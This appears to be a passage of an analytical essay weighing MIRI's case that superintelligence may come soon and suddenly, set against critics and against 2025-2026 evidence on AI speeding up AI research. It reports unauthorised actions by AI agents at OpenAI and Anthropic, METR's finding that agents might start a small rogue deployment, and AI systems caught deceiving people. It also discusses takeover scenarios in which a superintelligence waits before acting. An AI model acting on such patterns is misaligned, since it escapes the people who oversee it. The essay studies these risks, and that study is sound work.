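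The bet is still open. Its terms imply even odds of doom by 2030 only if interest is ignored. If Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI ends the world by then at *p*, he expects to repay 200 × (1 − *p*) dollars in 2017 money. With no interest, he breaks even at *p* = 50 percent. If he could invest the $100 at 2 percent above inflation, it would grow to about $129 in thirteen years, and he would break even at 35 percent. At 5.5 percent it would double, and he would break even at zero. For this reason, Caplan called it mainly a bet on interest rates. Yudkowsky also had Caplan announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world, so the bet is a poor guide to Yudkowsky's real forecast.

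The second bet, with Paul Christiano, was for credit, not money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. They therefore agreed that if AI won gold, a reader who had trusted them equally would have some reason to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If AI failed, Christiano would gain only about a tenth more weight than Yudkowsky, because 92 percent is not much more than 84. AI won gold in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

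Yudkowsky deserves credit for being less surprised, though a probability of "more than 16 percent" is hardly a prediction that it would happen. Christiano also noted that neither had thought about the question very carefully, and he was uneasy that many deep learning researchers would have sided with Yudkowsky. But he had said beforehand that if he lost, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40.

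### Whether it makes sense to act without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if people cannot act while uncertain, they will not act at all. How much this matters depends on how long a halt would take to arrange. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes five years, and that superintelligence has the same chance *h* of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. The probability that the halt comes too late is then 1 − (1 − *h*)⁵.

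| Yearly chance of arrival | Median wait | Too late if work on a halt starts now | Too late if it starts in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 14% | 19% |
| 10% | 7 years | 41% | 52% |
| 30% | 2 years | 83% | 92% |

The top and bottom rows have median waits close to MIRI's two bounds. Even in the slow case, the halt comes too late about one time in seven. Waiting two years for a clearer sign raises the chance of a late halt by between five and eleven percentage points. A government therefore has a reason to start early whichever row is right.

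The example is far too simple to settle the matter. The yearly chance would probably rise as AI speeds up research, or fall if investment collapsed. Waiting might also make a halt quicker to arrange, because a frightening incident could persuade governments to agree in months. Yudkowsky doubted this in 2017, arguing that a society that ignores a threat thirty years away will probably mishandle it when it is five years away.

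Halting too early also has drawbacks. In the slow case, there is an 86 percent chance that superintelligence would not have arrived within the five years even without a halt. People might go without new medicines and economic growth while governments kept intrusive controls on chips and research. A halt that seemed unnecessary might also collapse before anyone needed it.

Finally, the table gives only the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median probability for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent. If that is the risk once superintelligence exists, a late halt carries a 0.7 percent chance of such an outcome in the slow case, where the chance of arrival is 14 percent, and about 4 percent in the fast case, where it is 83 percent.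 Yudkowsky puts the risk above 99 percent, which leaves the table's figures almost unchanged, so disagreement about extinction makes more difference to these figures than disagreement about dates.

### His early predictions failed

Yudkowsky did once name dates. The Guardian points out that he claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic estimate for self-improving AI reaching superintelligence was 2020, and he put a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He also had a T-shirt that said "Singularity 2005".

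In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky discussed the 1999 forecast and the T-shirt. He said that he had been nineteen, that he had since changed his argument, and that the correct answer in 1999 would have been "I don't know". He disliked using his youthful mistakes as proof that nobody else could do better.

This is a fair reply about dates, because someone who has learned that he can't predict when things will happen should stop trying. But the nanotechnology prediction was also about the outcome. Before anybody had built the technology, he was confident on theoretical grounds that it would destroy humanity. That should make people slower to accept another such conclusion on his authority, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* questions that kind of trust. The earlier prediction doesn't refute his present argument, and The Guardian's reviewer acknowledged that even "a serial doom-monger"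 can be right.

### Whether anything could prove them wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about AI before superintelligence. The three have an interest in the outcome, since they founded Mechanize, a company they say critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, yet declared their theory compatible with both. The three also say that people who treat friendly behaviour as a possible disguise could as easily suspect that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

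S.K., a commenter on LessWrong, answered that no existing AI could survive on its own or take over, so none would gain anything by trying. On this view, the good behaviour of present systems does not count against the theory. The reply is logically sound, but accepting it means accepting much of the complaint, because the theory could be decisively tested only when failure would be fatal.

Some parts of the case can be tested earlier. If AI stalled for many years at the level of the best human scientists, MIRI would have been wrong that nothing special happens at that level. If agents that could clearly survive alone kept accepting shutdown when they had a real chance to escape, that would be some evidence against the motive to resist that MIRI expects. The timing claim is harder to test, because "It could be next year or in twenty" is compatible with almost anything that might happen this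 decade.

### The alternative of publishing dates

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, does give dates. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, and includes many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to roughly 75 percent in July 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

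They then used the errors to revise the forecast. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s. They also acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared earlier.

In December 2025, Yudkowsky invited people to challenge his view that Open Philanthropy had relied on bad timelines, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). In the debate that followed, he complained that the title of the *AI 2027* scenario would gain its team attention now but lose them credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked Yudkowsky for advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Another participant argued that Yudkowsky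 had been implying dates himself, through his bet with Caplan and by attacking long forecasts much more than short ones.

His worry about credibility is reasonable. "AI 2027" presented 2027 as a plausible year, not a confident prediction, but many people will remember only the title and may dismiss the danger if the year passes without disaster. MIRI avoids that risk by giving no date, but this also gives outsiders much less chance to find its mistakes and gives a government little help in judging whether it has two years or fifteen to arrange a halt.

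## Where critics disagree, and what the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

Some critics of MIRI deny that superintelligence is close. Others accept that it may be close but deny that it will arrive suddenly, so they expect people to have time to learn from their mistakes.

### Critics who say it is not close

The computer scientist Cal Newport, one of the firmest critics, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, or even whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks many key innovations are still missing, and that making large language models bigger will not be nearly enough. AI companies hope their models will find the missing ideas by improving themselves. Newport calls this idea a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s to avoid discussing technical details.

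Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this, allowing that superintelligence might need a new architecture and a decade of research. But if nobody knows how to build it, the number of missing innovations is also unknown, and Newport does not explain how he knows there are many. His dismissal of self-improvement was also harder to defend in November 2026 than in September, because outsiders had by then measured some self-improvement.

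Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, co-wrote the essay that called the theory unfalsifiable. In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better methods with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, until about ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too weak to make this likely.

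Erdil's forecast hardly contradicts MIRI's. His median is 2040, fourteen years away, and MIRI said only that it would be moderately surprised by a wait of two decades. By his own figure, if states took until 2029 to arrange a halt, there is about a one in five chance that they would be too late. He still thinks it is too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AI would treat people, and that disagreement may explain more of the difference over policy than their timelines do.

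### Critics who say it will not be sudden

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one chance to align an AI able to defeat it. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of their book for *Asterisk*, replies that this matters so much only if that AI is radically different from earlier ones. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, she argues, researchers can study systems much like the dangerous one and will have more than one chance. She complains that the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff, which is discussed in only two sentences in the introduction.

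She also points out that AI has improved along fairly predictable curves as developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. This counts against his earlier view of how AI would progress, though it doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He points out that the AI in the book's fictional scenario cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument works without a fast takeoff. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed. Engineers have learned a great deal from launching many spacecraft, but they would still get only one chance to deflect it. Similarly, people may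 learn something from a weak AI's failed takeover attempt, but they would gain no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms thinks present alignment research is useful but insufficient, and that slower progress would help.

Harms is right that there can be a single decisive try at any speed. But, as Collier argues, the chance of failing that try depends on how closely the rehearsals resemble it. An asteroid obeys the same physics as every earlier target, so a well-rehearsed deflection might have good odds. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that her original wording was too extreme, but still held that the book's story makes sense only with a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

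Kraus likewise finds no explanation of why there would be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to take over. Without such a break, developers could use each generation to help align the next. He also objects that people in the book's scenario barely react to its AI, Sable. When it finishes training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Its makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. In November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and by then at least one leading developer was publishing risk reports and letting outsiders examine its internal data. One proof doesn't show that an AI is as capable as Sable, but real AI already gets more scrutiny than Sable does in the book.

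Scott Alexander takes a middle position. In *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He then estimates how long two further steps would take.

| Time after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until AI is clearly smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
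| Until people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

On these odds, Collier is probably right that there will be years in which to learn. But a one-in-four chance of having less than a year is too high for a government to count on having years. Alexander says the speed of self-improvement is one of the biggest gaps in his model.

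### Is AI speeding up AI research enough to cause a jump?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

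METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

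Outsiders cannot fully check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to messier work, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR did look for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones.

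Even if AI really has doubled the pace of progress, that does not show that the feedback loop will run away. If the pace stays at double, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again each year, three years bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. The two cases look identical after the first year, and METR has measured roughly one year.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 timelines report that Yudkowsky criticised, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling is more alarming than it sounds. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments.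 If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times. Since researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster, she guesses that their work has now sped up about tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to support her. But METR (2026) warned in May that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In its early 2025 study, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. In July, METR (2026) made a separate estimate based on the eightfold growth in Anthropic's code output. By its simplest model, coding agents had made researchers about 2.8 times as productive, if they had previously spent half their time coding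 and each line was as good as before. This estimate is well below ten times, although it leaves out any help with other work.

There is also a dispute about what caused the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, doubling progress takes about three and a half times as much work if computing power for experiments stays the same, but only twice as much if it also doubles. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the result, but computing power for experiments is separate. If Tadepalli is right, progress depends more on the supply of chips, which is harder to speed up than software, and Erdil's doubts look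 stronger.

AI progress can also speed up without AI systems doing the research, when human researchers find a new technique. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three of four measures, compared with a steady trend since 2023, and attributes it largely to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, measures researchers' use of AI agents, the code and experiments they produce, and the capabilities of the resulting models. The agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex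 coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

These are a company's measurements of its own work, and researchers probably give agents the tasks they expect them to manage. AI also speeds up some tasks more than others, which limits the overall gain. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the project would go only twice as fast. In September, OpenAI had cautioned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress slower than its figures for code and experiments suggested. It still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

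A repeat of METR's assessment in late 2027 would help to settle the question, provided it also tracked computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's pace kept rising while that computing power grew no faster than before, Erdil would lose his main reason for doubt. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate despite much better models, the argument for a jump through self-improvement would be weaker. Newport should reconsider sooner if an AI system found one of the key innovations he considers missing. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, however, the repeat would come too late to be useful.

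### Gradual progress can still arrive early

Paul Christiano argued for years that AI takeoff would be gradual, while Yudkowsky expected a faster one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. That timeline is far shorter than he expected when he made his bet with Yudkowsky.

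So someone can expect smooth acceleration and still think the danger is only months away. This weakens Collier's objection in practice, because continuous progress helps only if researchers have time to use what they learn along the way.

Christiano was describing a possibility, though, and other alarmed observers are more cautious. Mowshowitz thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is less likely than not in 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 if nobody slows development. Many of these revisions followed the same METR report, so they are far from independent. If the report's redacted evidence were misleading, much of this apparent agreement would disappear.

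### Will there be warning that people can use?

Alexander defines a "warning shot" as an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of COVID in March 2020. He estimates a 50 percent chance that one will happen before the point of no return. If he is right, a government that waited for a warning shot would have a 50 percent chance of not getting one in time, however well it would have responded.

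He expects a warning mainly because AI systems are becoming capable faster than they are losing their worst lapses of judgement. A misaligned system might therefore act too early and be caught. But a superintelligence might emerge inside a laboratory and be clever enough to wait, while companies and the press dismiss smaller failures as ordinary bugs.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a largely sympathetic review in The Argument, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that waiting for more signs would be too dangerous if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but calls that possibility the weakest part of their argument. Researchers have already learned a lot from catching AI systems trying to deceive people, and might learn more before the danger becomes extreme.

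In *One Year Closer*, their post of 16 September, Yudkowsky and Soares highlighted the unauthorised actions of AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and emphasised how slowly the news came out. By their account, the trouble at OpenAI began in May, the company disclosed it only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Newport attributed the same events to plain negligence. He wrote that OpenAI had taken a fairly common technology, added dangerous features and removed restrictions because it wanted a good result on a hacking test. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but no catastrophe.

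Both readings can be partly right, since developers' carelessness is one way a misaligned AI might escape control. The incidents are some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares on the question of warning, because AI systems misbehaved visibly while they were still too weak to do lasting harm on a large scale, as gradualists expected. METR had even reported, in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, that agents inside four leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment".

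The response fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view better. On 29 October OpenAI described several layers of monitoring meant to let staff intervene before an incident escalates. Collier and Kraus have this sort of correction in mind, and it may work on the next models. But it would let development continue more safely, and MIRI wants development to stop. Harms had said a year earlier that developers already saw a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to serve as a fire alarm. Jurkovic, who wants a pause, thinks US federal action would need an incident roughly ten times as severe. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares deserve only modest credit, because nearly any incident that didn't lead to a halt would have matched their prediction.

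Companies can also keep warnings private. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

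Anthropic may have crossed one of its own thresholds while its staff were unsure whether it had, even though it was trying to measure the relevant quantity. This would be much like what Yudkowsky had feared. The threshold was an early one, and outside reviewers raised the problem within about three months. That would be quick enough if progress takes years, but rather slow if Christiano is right.

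Yudkowsky and Soares would have reason to change their minds if a developer or government stopped work after a non-lethal incident, found the cause, and the fix still worked in a much more capable model. Critics who argue that developers can learn step by step should change theirs if the same misconduct came back in stronger models after developers believed they had fixed it, or if a much worse incident again led to better monitoring but no delay.
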